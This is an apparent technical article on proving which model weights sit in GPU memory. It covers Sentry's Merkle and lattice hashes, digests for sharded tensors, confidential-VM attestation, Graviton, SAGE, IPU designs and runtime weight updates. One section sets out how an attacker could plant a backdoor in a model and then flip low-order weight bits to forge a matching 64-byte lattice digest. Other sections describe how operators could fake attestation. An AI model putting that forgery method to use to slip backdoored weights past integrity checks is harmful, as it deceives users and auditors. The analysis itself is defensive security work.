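4. Sentry compares the root with the one that the model's producer signed and checks the signature, also on the GPU.

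A 140 GB model has about 17.1 million blocks, and halving the number of digests until one remains takes 25 rounds. Most of these rounds don't use the GPU's main memory, because a group of up to 512 threads reads 1,024 digests and reduces them to one in fast on-chip memory. After the first hashing step, the whole tree needs only three passes over main memory.

The weights don't lie in one piece, which complicates step 2. PyTorch stores each tensor in a continuous stretch of GPU memory but puts the next tensor wherever there is room. Gan and Ghodsi built three variants to deal with this, and measured the extra memory each one needs. The figures here are for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters:

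| Variant | How it reads the scattered tensors | Extra GPU memory | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coalesced | Copies them all into one continuous buffer and hashes that | 8,623 MB | Slightly slower than in-place |
| Per-layer | Builds a tree for each tensor, then hashes the tensors' digests together | 54 MB | Usually the slowest |
| In-place | Looks up the address of each block in a table and reads it where it lies | 54 MB | Usually the fastest |

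The coalesced variant needs room for a second copy of the model, so it can't run on a server whose GPUs are full of weights. (At 32 bits each, GPT2-XL's weights would take only about 6.4 GB. The figure of 8,623 MB is almost exactly 2³³ bytes plus one 32-byte digest per block, so Sentry probably pads the buffer to a power of two.) The in-place variant stores little except the digests. If its overhead scales with model size, a 140 GB model would need roughly 1 GB extra, which an operator can free before the serving engine allocates the rest of the memory.

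Per-layer hashing is slow for models with many small tensors. ResNet152, an image model with 932 tensors, took longer to hash than VGG19, which has 2.4 times as many parameters but only 38 tensors. But per-layer hashing gives the user a digest for every tensor, so they can see which ones changed. This helps when someone fine-tunes part of a model and must show that the rest is unchanged. The signed payload is also larger, at 294 KB for ResNet152 compared with 558 bytes for a single digest.

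The three variants should give different roots for the same model. In the coalesced buffer, a block can contain the end of one tensor and the start of the next, while the in-place variant ends each tensor with a short block. The producer and the user therefore have to agree on the variant, block size and hash function as well as on the weights.

In Gan and Ghodsi's algorithms as printed, the tree hashes the contents of the tensors but not their names, shapes or number formats, so an auditor would still see a matching root if the GPU decoded the weights in the wrong format.

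### Speed, and what the tests covered

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, with a CPU program based on Sigstore, a system for signing software. The in-place tree was 11 to 269 times as fast. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, which CPUs compute slowly. With SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, the largest speedup was about 30 times.

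The speedups are a little misleading, because the CPU program hashes the model in sequence while the GPU builds a tree, which a CPU can also do. A 30-fold gain over one core at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second puts the GPU at 42 to 84 GB per second. If each of the test machine's 64 cores hashed 1.4 GB per second, the slower rate implied by the Intel Labs paper, together they would reach about the same speed, 90 GB per second, provided that main memory could supply data that fast. The better reason to hash on the GPU is that the weights are already there.

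At those speeds, hashing 140 GB would take 1.7 to 3.3 seconds, a small addition to the load time. This is an extrapolation, since GPT2-XL was the largest model tested and a 140 GB model doesn't fit on the card. Gan and Ghodsi did not test a model split across several GPUs, and their signed digests assume that the user's copy has the same layout as the producer's.

They also argue that Sentry suits direct loading from a drive to the GPU, where the CPU can't do the hashing. But their tests ran NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage in its compatibility mode, which passes the data through CPU memory. The design should work with true direct loading because it reads the weights only after they reach GPU memory, but they didn't measure this.

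The tests also do not cover confidential mode. Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four GPU models (the RTX A6000, V100, A30 and A100) compute identical digests, but all four predate the Hopper generation, the first to support that mode. Hashing would probably lose little speed in confidential mode, because the data stays on the GPU while the program reads it.

### A hash that adds up

A root covers one arrangement of blocks in one order. That is awkward for a model spread over several GPUs, each holding a part. Sentry's other method, the lattice hash, gives digests that a program can add together. Bellare and Micciancio, in *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*, introduced the idea in 1997. With the block's position included, the formula is:

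LtHash(M) = h(1 ‖ M₁) + h(2 ‖ M₂) + … + h(k ‖ Mₖ) mod q

Here M₁ to Mₖ are the blocks, and h is an ordinary hash function whose output the program reads as a row of small numbers. The program adds the rows position by position and keeps the remainder after dividing by q. Sentry uses 16-bit numbers and q = 2¹⁶, so it drops anything that overflows 16 bits. Bellare and Micciancio showed that the simpler method of combining the hashes with XOR is insecure, because an attacker can find collisions by solving linear equations.

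If S and T are sets of blocks with none in common, then

LtHash(S) + LtHash(T) = LtHash(S ∪ T)

so two machines can each hash their own blocks, and anyone can add the results. The order doesn't matter either. Sentry uses this to add the digests of small tensors while it is still hashing the large ones, which made its per-layer variant 5% to 41% faster. For GPT2-XL, the in-place lattice hash ran up to 500 times as fast as a CPU version that Gan and Ghodsi wrote for comparison.

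Because the sum doesn't depend on order, each hash has to include the block's position, or an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the digest. Gan and Ghodsi say that Sentry joins the block's index to the data before hashing, but their printed algorithm for the per-layer variant uses the layer's index instead. If the code follows the printed algorithm, swapping two blocks within a tensor doesn't change the digest. In a matrix with rows of 4,096 16-bit weights, a block is exactly one row. If that matrix is the model's output table, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word), swapping two rows would make the model output each of those tokens in place of the other.

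Repeated blocks would also be a problem if the layer's index were the only index in the hash. Identical blocks in a tensor would then have identical hashes, and 65,536 copies of any 16-bit number add up to zero modulo 2¹⁶. A 537 MB tensor made of one block repeated 65,536 times would have a digest of zero, whatever the block contained. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) explains that, for a related additive hash, sizes that are safe when every item is different become very insecure when items can repeat. Anyone adopting Sentry's lattice hash should check which index the code uses.

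### Why 64 bytes is too short

Sentry's lattice digest is 64 bytes long, or 32 numbers of 16 bits. Gan and Ghodsi say they followed the implementation in Folly, Meta's open-source C++ library, but Folly's digests are much longer. Folly's source code requires at least 1,000 numbers, and the smallest ready-made version has 1,024 numbers of 16 bits, or 2,048 bytes (Meta, 2025). Kevin Lewi and three colleagues analyzed this size in 2019, when Meta was still called Facebook and used the hash to check database updates (Facebook, *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation*, 2019). The developers of the Solana blockchain also chose 2,048 bytes. *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* (Prumo, Cesena and colleagues, 2024) cites Lewi and colleagues' analysis for 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

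With an ordinary hash function, 64 bytes would be more than enough. Addition is what weakens the shorter digest. An attacker can prepare many slightly different versions of each block and then search for a choice of versions whose hashes add up to the right total. Wagner, in *A Generalized Birthday Problem*, showed how to do this quickly. The attacker combines the lists of versions in pairs and keeps only the combinations that cancel in the first few bits. Then the attacker pairs up the shortened lists and cancels some more bits, and so on until the whole sum is right. For a digest of n bits and k lists, the work is about

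k · 2^(n / (1 + log₂ k))

With more blocks to vary, the attack gets cheaper, and a model has millions of blocks. For Sentry's digest, n is 512:

| Blocks the attacker varies | Weights they contain | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 1 MB | about 2⁷¹ |
| 65,536 | 537 MB | about 2⁴⁶ |
| 1,048,576 | 8.6 GB | about 2⁴⁴ |

An attacker with a few GPUs could probably carry out 2⁴⁴ steps, roughly 20 trillion. The last row needs about 22 million versions of each block. A block contains 4,096 weights of 16 bits, and choosing whether to flip the lowest bit in each of 25 weights gives 33 million versions. These flips should hardly affect the model, because each changes a weight by the smallest possible amount.

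An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor like the one by Fogel and colleagues, then adjust the lowest bits in a million other blocks until the digest equals the one the producer signed. Sentry would accept the result. This follows from Wagner's formula, but nobody has demonstrated the attack on Sentry. Wagner used the same method to show that a 256-bit additive hash proposed for network disks could be inverted in about 2⁴⁰ steps, and concluded that such hashes need more than 1,600 bits for even 80-bit security. For a 2,048-byte digest, the formula gives a minimum of about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

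The 64-byte digest is still fine for catching accidents, because the chance that a random fault leaves it unchanged is negligible. To protect against a deliberate forger, Sentry users should either choose the Merkle tree with SHA-256, which doesn't add hashes together, or lengthen the lattice digest.

Longer digests take more computation and memory. Solana's version uses BLAKE3, which does about as much work to produce 2,048 bytes of output as to read 2,048 bytes of input. That adds about 25% to the work for an 8,192-byte block, but triples it for a 1,024-byte one. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because Sentry writes the digest of every block to a buffer before it starts adding. With a 2,048-byte digest for each 8,192-byte block, the buffer would be a quarter of the size of the model, or 35 GB for a 140 GB model. To avoid this, the program would have to add each digest to a running total as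 soon as it is ready. The completed total doesn't have to be stored or transmitted in full, because a final hash can shorten it to 32 bytes, as in Solana's design.

### Loaded tensors seldom match the file

A tensor digest is useful only if the verifier has something to compare it with. Sentry's users can compare it with the producer's signature because both sides load the model in the same form. Serving engines usually change the form, for example by converting number formats or quantizing. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists other common changes: joining two matrices that the file stores separately, stacking some models' many small expert networks into one large tensor, and renaming tensors from older files.

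Some models use one tensor in two roles, for example to embed input tokens and to compute scores for output tokens. The file may contain the tensor once while the program lists it under two names, so hashing every entry in the list would hash it twice.

Splitting the model across GPUs changes the form of the weights again. AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* describes a version of vLLM for Amazon's own accelerators. Each process reads only its slice of each tensor from the safetensors file, pads or joins the slices as needed, and sends them to its device, so no process holds a complete tensor to hash.

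Padding can be substantial. According to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training very large models, one matrix in DSV4-Pro has only 512 rows, and splitting it across 64 GPUs in an 8-bit format would pad it to four times its size. Three quarters of the resident tensor would then be values that exist in no file. (The training system avoids this by giving every GPU a full copy of such matrices.)

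### A matrix on two GPUs

A small example makes clear what splitting does to digests. Take this matrix W, stored in the file row by row:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Row 4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Suppose the hash uses blocks of four values, so each row is one block. Engines split some matrices by row and others by column. In PyTorch's layout, each row produces one output and each column takes one input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. If the GPUs divide the rows, each computes some of the outputs. If they divide the columns, each computes a partial sum for every output, and the GPUs then add these sums. Confusingly, engineers call the split by rows column-parallel and the split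 by columns row-parallel.

If the matrix is split by rows, GPU 0 holds 1 to 8 and GPU 1 holds 9 to 16. Each GPU has two whole blocks, in the same order as in the file. With a Merkle tree, each GPU hashes its two blocks and combines their digests into one, and hashing the two results together gives the root of the whole matrix.

This works because the split falls between two branches of the tree. With six rows, GPU 0 would hold three blocks, and the third would have to pair with a block on GPU 1.

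The lattice hash doesn't have this restriction, but GPU 1 must number its blocks 3 and 4. If both GPUs start counting at 1, the sum won't match the digest of the whole matrix. The sum also won't change if the GPUs load each other's halves, so comparing sums wouldn't detect this error.

**Split by columns.** GPU 0 holds 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14, in that order. Its first block of four is 1, 2, 5, 6, and neither that nor any other block on either GPU is a block of the original matrix. So neither kind of digest can be combined into the one for the whole matrix. The comments in Folly's source similarly warn that adding "Hello" and then " World" gives a different result from adding "Hello World", because the hash works on separate objects, not a stream.

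The remedy is to choose blocks that neither split cuts through, and to label each with its place in the original matrix. Let each block be half a row, and hash it together with the tensor's name, the row and the first column. After the split by columns, GPU 0 computes

h(W, 1, 1, [1 2]) + h(W, 2, 1, [5 6]) + h(W, 3, 1, [9 10]) + h(W, 4, 1, [13 14])

and GPU 1 computes the four terms that start at column 3. After a split by rows, GPU 0 computes both halves of rows 1 and 2 instead. Either way the GPUs compute the same eight terms between them, so the total is the same.

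A Merkle tree over half-row blocks has the same leaves for both splits, but after a split by columns, every pair of neighboring leaves is on two different GPUs. The GPUs would have to send all their leaf digests to one place to build the tree. Tang (2016), in *On the Impossibility of Merkle Merge Homomorphism*, proved that the roots of Merkle trees can't in general be merged into the root for the combined data. For the example:

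| Digest of the whole matrix | Split by rows | Split by columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One SHA-256 hash | GPU 1 has to continue from GPU 0's unfinished hash | The GPUs have to take turns for every half row |
| Merkle tree, full-row blocks | Hash the two partial roots together | Impossible without moving weights |
| Merkle tree, half-row blocks | Hash the two partial roots together | Possible if one program collects every leaf digest |
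| Lattice hash, full-row blocks | Add, if the numbering is global | Impossible without moving weights |
| Lattice hash, half-row blocks with coordinates | Add | Add |

Collecting the leaf digests is practical. At 32 bytes for each 8,192-byte block, they total 547 MB for a 140 GB model, which is little data to move between GPUs. A team that wants to avoid the long lattice digest can collect the leaf digests and keep SHA-256.

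The same arithmetic applies to block sizes for real models. A matrix with 8,192 columns of 16-bit weights has rows of 16,384 bytes, or two of Sentry's default blocks. Splitting the columns across two GPUs keeps the blocks whole, but splitting them across four would cut every block in half. A block 128 columns wide and 32 rows high also contains 8,192 bytes, and it stays whole when the columns are split across up to 64 GPUs. Hashing would be somewhat slower, because the GPU has to gather each block from 32 separate stretches of memory.

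Adding the GPUs' digests works only if no two GPUs hold the same weights, but small tensors are often copied in full to every GPU. If every GPU includes its copy, the sum counts the tensor several times. If only one does, the total is right, but a damaged copy on another GPU would go unnoticed. Each GPU should therefore compute a separate digest of its duplicated tensors for the verifier to compare with the reference value.

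### Three ways to get a reference value

A program can take the weights in GPU memory, reverse each step the loader took, and compare the results with digests of the tensors in the verified file. Hugging Face's library already has much of the code for this. Its loader describes joins and splits as a list of operations, and Hugging Face says these are "fully reversible", so that saving a model returns the original checkpoint. The comparison should still be tensor by tensor, because a newly saved file could have the same tensors in a different order and so have a different digest.

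This method needs only one reference value per tensor, whatever the engine or number of GPUs. But it can't undo a step that discards information, such as rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, because many different originals round to the same values. If the reversal removes padding, the hash doesn't cover it, so the program should separately check that the padding contains the expected zeros.

The program can also **hash by name and coordinates**, without rebuilding anything. It hashes each block in GPU memory under its original tensor name and position, as in the matrix example, and adds the results. This works even if tensors have been split, joined, stacked or renamed, and it needs almost no extra memory. It fails when the values change, so it doesn't work after quantization either.

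The program needs a map showing which original weight each memory address should hold. The loader can supply this map because it placed the weights. vLLM (2026) describes recording the steps its loaders take to turn full tensors into each GPU's share, then using the recorded plan to send new weights from a training system. The post calls the plan "correct by construction" because it comes from the loaders themselves. That works well for a transfer but is weak for an audit, because a check that uses the loader's map also inherits its mistakes. If the loader puts row 5 where the model expects row 6, the check will compare that address against row 5 and pass. An independent map takes more work to build but can reveal such a mistake.

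**Recording a trusted load.** Someone loads the verified file on a machine they trust, with the same software and settings, and records a digest of each GPU's tensors exactly as they are laid out in memory. Later loads must produce the same digests. This is the only one of the three methods that covers quantization, and no one has to write a reversal or a map. Developers already use it to look for bugs. For SGLang, another serving engine, zhaochenyang20 proposed in *Refactor Refit Unit Tests with SHA256 Verification* using SHA-256 to test that weights are bit-for-bit identical to the target after each of the engine's three ways of updating them.

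Each set of reference digests is valid for only one configuration. A team with three versions of its engine, two possible numbers of GPUs and two number formats needs twelve sets, and every upgrade adds more. Loading also has to be deterministic. If an engine's quantization arithmetic gives slightly different results on another GPU, untampered weights will fail the check. And since the reference comes from the same loader, the check misses bugs that also occur on the trusted machine, such as a dropped tensor.

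| | Undo the changes | Name and coordinates | Trusted load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting, joining, stacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantization | No | No | Yes, if deterministic |
| Reference values needed | One set per model | One set per model | One set per configuration |
| Could find a loader's own mistake | Yes, if the reversal is independent | Yes, if the map is independent | No |
| Extra GPU memory | Room for the rebuilt tensor | Very little | Very little |

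Hashing by name and coordinates seems the best choice for an engine that doesn't quantize, because one published set of digests works for every customer's hardware. If the engine quantizes, a trusted load is the only option, but the team can limit that method's weaknesses by checking the first load with one of the other methods before quantization begins.

A team can also avoid most of the problem by converting the weights before signing them. It quantizes and splits the model once, writes the result to new files in the exact form that the GPUs will hold, and publishes digests of those tensors, so the loader only has to copy them. AWS also recommends matching the model's code to the checkpoint, but so that the loader can read, process and send tensors at the same time. However, the original developer did not sign the new files, so the team has to publish how it converted them, and others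 have to be able to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

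## Getting evidence of the GPU-side hash to an outside party

The operator hashes the weights in GPU memory on its own machine, so an outside customer or inspector sees only what the operator sends. A digest is a short string that anyone can copy. A dishonest operator can therefore send a matching digest without breaking the hash function.

### How an operator can forge the answer

Suppose an operator advertises the published 140 GB model but serves a 4-bit version of about 35 GB. If a customer asks for the tensor digest and the correct value is public, the operator can send that value without hashing anything.

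The customer can choose a nonce and ask for the hash of the nonce followed by the weights, which the operator can't look up. To check the answer, the customer needs their own copy of the weights, or a stock of nonces and answers computed earlier from a trusted copy. But the operator can keep the genuine weights on a disk and hash those while the GPU computes with a 4-bit version. A deadline doesn't help much, because a server with many CPU cores could hash about as fast as a GPU.

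A hash computed on the right GPU may still cover the wrong copy of the weights. A hashing program reads whatever addresses its caller supplies. The operator can load the genuine weights, hash them and then replace them, or keep them in memory and run a smaller model stored alongside. The driver can also change the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, so the hashing program and the model could read different data at the same address.

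Gan and Ghodsi don't try to prevent any of this, because Sentry trusts the user who runs the check. That is reasonable for someone checking a model they downloaded, who has no motive to fake the result, but an inference provider reporting to customers may have one. They suggest that secure enclaves on the GPU could relax the assumption, and they describe NVIDIA's confidential mode as complementary to Sentry, but they did not build the combination.

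### Attesting the software that computes the digest

The practical answer on current GPUs is to run the check inside a confidential VM, so that the processor's report identifies the code that produced the digest. The full procedure would be:

1. The VM boots from an image containing the GPU driver, the serving engine and the hashing program. The launch measurement, or a root hash that it covers, commits to all three.
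2. Software in the VM verifies the GPU's attestation report, and the engine loads the weights into protected GPU memory.
3. The engine gives the hashing program the address, name and position of every tensor it will compute with. The program hashes them on the GPU, and the VM reads back the digest over the encrypted channel.
4. On an Intel processor, the software extends runtime measurement register 3 with the digest before the server accepts any requests.
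5. The verifier sends a nonce. The software requests a CPU report and fills the 64 bytes of report data with

   SHA-512(nonce ‖ tensor digest ‖ server's public key)

6. The verifier checks the signature and the measurements of the VM, recomputes register 3 and the report data, and compares the tensor digest with the reference value.

The public key ties the report to the encrypted connection, as in Tinfoil's design. The hash's three inputs should have fixed lengths so that no one can move bytes from one input to the next without changing the hash.

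Intel's TDX has four of these registers, and the boot process normally uses the first three. Arm's design for confidential VMs also specifies four. AMD's SEV-SNP has none, though it has the 64 bytes of report data. An operator on AMD can add a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip with registers of this kind, but the verifier then has to trust that software too.

Where both are available, the register is better evidence than report data alone. An attacker who takes over the VM after start-up can request a new report with any digest in the report data, but can't remove a digest from the register. So if the measured software loaded the wrong weights and recorded their digest, that evidence remains until the VM restarts. The register doesn't help if the software loaded the right weights and recorded their digest, and the attacker then overwrote the weights.

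The nonce shows only that the processor signed the report recently. The software may have hashed the weights days earlier. A verifier who needs a recent hash has to check that the measured code rehashes the weights for each request or records when it last hashed them.

Most of the remaining trust is in the VM's own software:

| Component | How it could falsify the result | Evidence about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
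| Processor | Sign a false report | The manufacturer's certificates |
| VM firmware and operating system | Alter the digest before it reaches the report | Launch measurement, boot registers |
| GPU kernel driver | Point the hashing program at a different copy | Measurement of the VM's file system |
| CUDA libraries | Run a different hashing program, or change its answer | Measurement of the file system or container |
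| Serving engine | Leave tensors off the list, or compute with others | Measurement of the container and start-up command |
| GPU firmware | Ignore the page tables or leak session keys | GPU attestation report |

The closed-source CUDA libraries are the hardest of these to review. The VM's isolation can also fail. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers since 2022 on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX, and note that fixing them requires prompt firmware and microcode updates. A verifier should therefore reject reports from processors with outdated firmware, even if the measurements match.

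### Measuring memory from inside the GPU

The VM's software would matter less if the GPU could measure its own memory. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes a GPU design that does this. It changes the command processor, which receives work from the driver, but not the computing cores or memory controller.

Graviton adds a command called `CH_MEASURE`. It takes a range of addresses and returns a digest of the memory pages in that range, with an authentication code computed from a secret key. The GPU shares this key with the user's trusted software, which runs in a protected environment on the CPU.

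Volos and colleagues use the command to measure only a small decryption program, though it could also cover weights. Their software first copies this program to the GPU in plaintext, then has the GPU measure the memory holding it to make sure that nobody altered it on the way. Everything else, including the model, arrives encrypted, and the program checks each transfer against an expected tag before decrypting it. The initial weights are therefore authenticated on arrival, but the GPU never produces a digest of them.

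The measurement also isn't evidence for an outsider, because its authentication code, like an AES-GCM tag, is computed with a shared key. Graviton has a signing key for attestation, but the GPU signs its statement when the secure channel is created, before any weights arrive. The statement covers the firmware version, debugging settings and the user's public key.

Graviton's control over page tables is at least as useful as its measurement command, because it stops a hostile host driver from swapping the data at an address after the hash. The command processor records the owner of every 4 KB page. It won't map a page into another user's address space, or unmap one without authorization from the owner's software. The record takes 12 MB for a GPU with 6 GB of memory, or about 0.2%.

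No GPU with these features exists. Outsiders can't reprogram the command processor of an NVIDIA card, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new commands in software on two consumer cards. Their benchmarks ran 17% to 33% slower, mostly because of encryption. They report timings for four of the new commands but not for `CH_MEASURE`, so the paper doesn't show how long that command would take on a large model.

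### Checking an ordinary GPU by timing it

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) used an unmodified NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU without a confidential mode, partly because attackers have repeatedly extracted secret keys embedded in hardware.

SAGE relies on the fact that extra work takes extra time:

1. A verifier program runs in an SGX enclave on the same machine. SGX is an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. The verifier copies a checking program to the GPU and sends it random challenges.
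2. The checking program computes a checksum of its own code, reading it in an unpredictable order that depends on the challenge. It keeps all of the GPU's processing units busy.
3. The verifier computes the same checksum and measures how long the GPU took. A modified program should either return a wrong checksum or need additional instructions, which make it late.
4. If the answer is correct and on time, the two sides agree on a secret key. The checking program then hashes the user's GPU program together with a random value r, as SHA-256(r ‖ code), and the verifier compares the result.
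5. The checking program starts the user's program directly, leaving no gap in which to switch it.

The hash in step 4 covers program code, not weights, and the checksum covers only a 524,288-byte buffer. The verifier can use the new key to authenticate data it sends to the GPU, so weights could have the same protection in transit as in Graviton, but SAGE doesn't measure them once they arrive.

The timing margin is narrow. The genuine checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. With one do-nothing instruction added to the loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. They conclude that an attacker can't insert even one instruction without being detected.

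However, that test left out self-modifying code, a defense the design needs to stop an attacker from running an altered program while checksumming a clean copy elsewhere in memory. With this defense on, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, which leaves an attacker some spare computing capacity. One variant restored full speed, but the verifier then needed 497 seconds on an AMD processor and 2,337 on an Intel one to compute the expected checksum, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They did not demonstrate tight timing with the complete defense in a usable form.

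An outside party can't do the timing over the internet, because network delays are much longer than the margin. They have to attest the enclave and rely on its result. They must also trust the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, which stay outside the enclave.

In principle, the user's program could be a hashing program like Sentry's, and the enclave could verify that exactly this program had read the weights. But SAGE has to repeat the timed check before it can trust a different GPU program, and a serving engine launches many programs for each token, so SAGE would suit a single long calculation better than a chatbot.

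### Fixing in advance how the program uses the weights

None of these approaches measures both the weights and how the computation uses them. The closest is an experimental design for Graphcore's IPU, an AI accelerator with about 900 MB of on-chip memory spread over 1,472 cores. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023), from a Microsoft and Graphcore project, describes the design, which adds hardware encryption and a separate security chip that signs attestation reports.

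An IPU's compiler decides in advance which core holds which data, when each transfer happens and what each core computes, whereas on a GPU the host's software makes many of these decisions while the model runs. A hash of the compiled IPU program therefore also covers where the weights go and which calculations read them. To load one set of weights for checking and compute with another, an operator would need a different program, which would have a different hash.

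According to an earlier version of the paper, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, the report covers:

- the IPU's configuration registers
- the small program that loads the compiled program
- the job manifest, which contains a hash of the compiled program for each IPU
- a hash of the details of the run: the security chip's public key, the participants' certificates, the participant responsible for each stream of data, and the number of any checkpoint the job resumes from

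The initial weights aren't on the list. The model's developer encrypts them beforehand and releases the key only after checking the report. The IPU then reads the weights in pieces of up to 1 KB. Hardware checks each piece's authentication tag, and the program checks that the piece is the one it expected, so the host can't alter, repeat or reorder pieces.

This is good evidence for the developer, who knows what they encrypted. An outsider learns only whose certificate belongs to the stream that carried the weights. If the developer encrypted a different model of the same shape, the report wouldn't show it. Adding a digest of the weights to the manifest looks like a modest change, since it already has one of the program.

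The tests used a real chip on a development board running at reduced speed. It trained three small image models, and for the largest the protection added 3% to the running time. The prototype supported only one IPU, and it did not hash the compiled program after decrypting it, so it did not check the program against the manifest. Someone with physical access could also tamper with the connections to the security chip, which were outside the IPU.

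### Snapshots that the operator doesn't control

In all of these designs, the operator knows when the measurement will happen. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed having the chip's firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network weights stored in device memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. This was meant to let governments verify that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to train models in violation of agreed rules.

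The scheme has two other parts besides the snapshots. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove that it led to the weights in the snapshot, and governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build up an untracked stock. An inspector would check the snapshot against the developer's own record of the run, so they would not need a published digest. The scheme is also meant to keep models, data and training settings confidential.

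An operator who can't predict when snapshots will be taken can't put the right weights in place just for the check. But the firmware would have to find the weights among the other data in device memory, and a model that runs only between two snapshots would go undetected. A customer of an inference service would also need access to a reference value to compare with the snapshot.

Commercial GPUs have since taken a different approach. NVIDIA's Hopper generation introduced what Gu and colleagues call the first commercial confidential computing for GPUs, which leaves the driver and the management of the GPU to the VM. They also mention the research system Honeycomb, which analyzes GPU programs at load time, and a growing body of work on making NVIDIA's confidential mode faster. NVIDIA's public documentation for Blackwell and Vera Rubin doesn't describe weight snapshots.

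### What a GPU vendor would have to add

The parts for a signed measurement of the weights mostly exist in these designs. A vendor could combine them like this:

1. Software in the VM registers the weights with the GPU's firmware as a list of address ranges, giving each tensor's name, number format and position in the model.
2. The firmware makes those ranges read-only and takes over the page tables for them, as Graviton's command processor does. The driver can't remap them without ending the registration.
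3. The firmware has the ranges hashed by a program that the vendor has signed.
4. The GPU signs a report containing the digest, a hash of the list of ranges, the verifier's nonce and a counter that increases whenever the registration changes.

NVIDIA's GPUs already have a plausible place for steps 3 and 4. Gu and colleagues found evidence that a small security processor called SEC2 produces the attestation report and that only SEC2 can access the chip's identity key. It can already verify data, and it accepts work from both the kernel driver and CUDA. (An NVIDIA talk credited another processor on the chip with attestation, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the job moved between generations.)

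The signed list would show which memory the GPU hashed, but not whether the model reads from it. Limited memory prevents some cheating. Two H100s have 160 GB in total, so with 140 GB of genuine weights locked in memory, the 35 GB quantized copy doesn't fit. The operator would also lose most of the savings, since the genuine weights would still occupy the expensive memory. But a much smaller model would fit, and so would the quantized copy on GPUs with more memory. To rule out these substitutions, the firmware would also have to measure the GPU programs and the addresses they receive, which is much harder on a GPU than on an IPU.

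Hashing the weights on the GPU's main cores looks fast enough. In Volos and colleagues' tests, a consumer card hashed 64 MB in 0.58 milliseconds, and at that rate 140 GB would take a little over one second. A small controller like SEC2 would probably be far too slow, so the firmware would have to start a program on the main cores and keep anything from interfering with it. The copy engines could instead hash the weights as they arrive, since they already compute a tag for every chunk, but that hash would not reflect any quantization the GPU performs afterward.

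The firmware can't hash all of GPU memory because much of it holds intermediate results that change with every token, so the digest would never match a reference value. The software therefore has to register the ranges to hash, and a mistake or lie in that list would weaken the check. A separate checker could compare the names and sizes in the list with those of the published model's tensors, which would at least reveal any that are missing.

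A measurement command can also leak secret weights. If anyone could request the digest of a two-byte range, they could hash all 65,536 possible values to find the match, recovering the model one weight at a time. The firmware would need to set a large minimum range, such as a whole tensor, and restrict who can make requests. Even full-size digests reveal when two providers use identical weights, and separate digests for each tensor would show which layers a secret model shares with a public one. A keyed digest would hide this from anyone without the key.

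Reference values would have to come from the model's developer, who decides what the right weights are, or from a trusted load if the engine quantizes the weights. NVIDIA's tokens would also need a field for the digest, so that the customer could compare it with the reference value. In the draft token format by Kostal and colleagues, the digest could go in the list of components without a reference value.

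## Keeping track of weights that change after loading

Even a digest that the GPU signs describes the weights only at the moment the hashing program read them. The engine may then run for weeks. During that time, its operator can use the engine's own features to replace the weights, and faults or other software can also change them.

### Changes that serving engines support

In reinforcement learning, a trainer keeps adjusting a model while a serving engine generates text with the latest version. Restarting the engine for every version would take too long, so the trainer overwrites the weights in GPU memory. Training frameworks used to maintain their own near-identical code for this, and vLLM (2026) added a built-in interface to replace it.

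According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*, the trainer and the engine connect once. For each new version, the engine prepares for the update, receives the tensors in one or more batches and does any processing they still need. Most of vLLM's transfer methods send tensors directly from the trainer, so the engine doesn't open a weight file. SGLang documents three ways to update a running engine, including from disk and directly from tensors.

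A digest computed at start-up doesn't cover weights that arrive later. Hashing the new tensors on arrival isn't quite enough either. In the method that vLLM describes for very large models, each GPU process processes the tensors further after the transfer and before changing the live weights, so the hash has to cover the result of that processing. vLLM also keeps a version label for the weights, but the label isn't evidence of which weights are loaded. One endpoint (a web address that accepts commands) changes the label without changing the weights, and an update changes the label only if the trainer requests it.

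An *adapter* modifies a model and leaves its original weights alone. In the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each adapted matrix W gets two thin matrices, A and B, and for an input x the engine computes

output = Wx + B(Ax)

sometimes with a scaling factor on the second term. The result is the same as if W + BA had replaced W, but a digest of W still matches the published one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, A and B together have 131,072 values, or 0.8% as many as W. These values are resident weights too, so they need a digest of their own. Spoczynski and Melara add that the measurement should tie the adapter to its base model.

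vLLM can load adapters at start-up, or later if the operator sets `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* advises against the second option in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. With certain plugins, a request that names an unknown adapter makes the engine look for it in a local directory or on Hugging Face. An operator can also replace an adapter under the same name, so a name in a request log doesn't identify the weights. For some speech models, the operator can register an adapter that vLLM applies whenever a prompt contains audio, even though the customer never asked for it.

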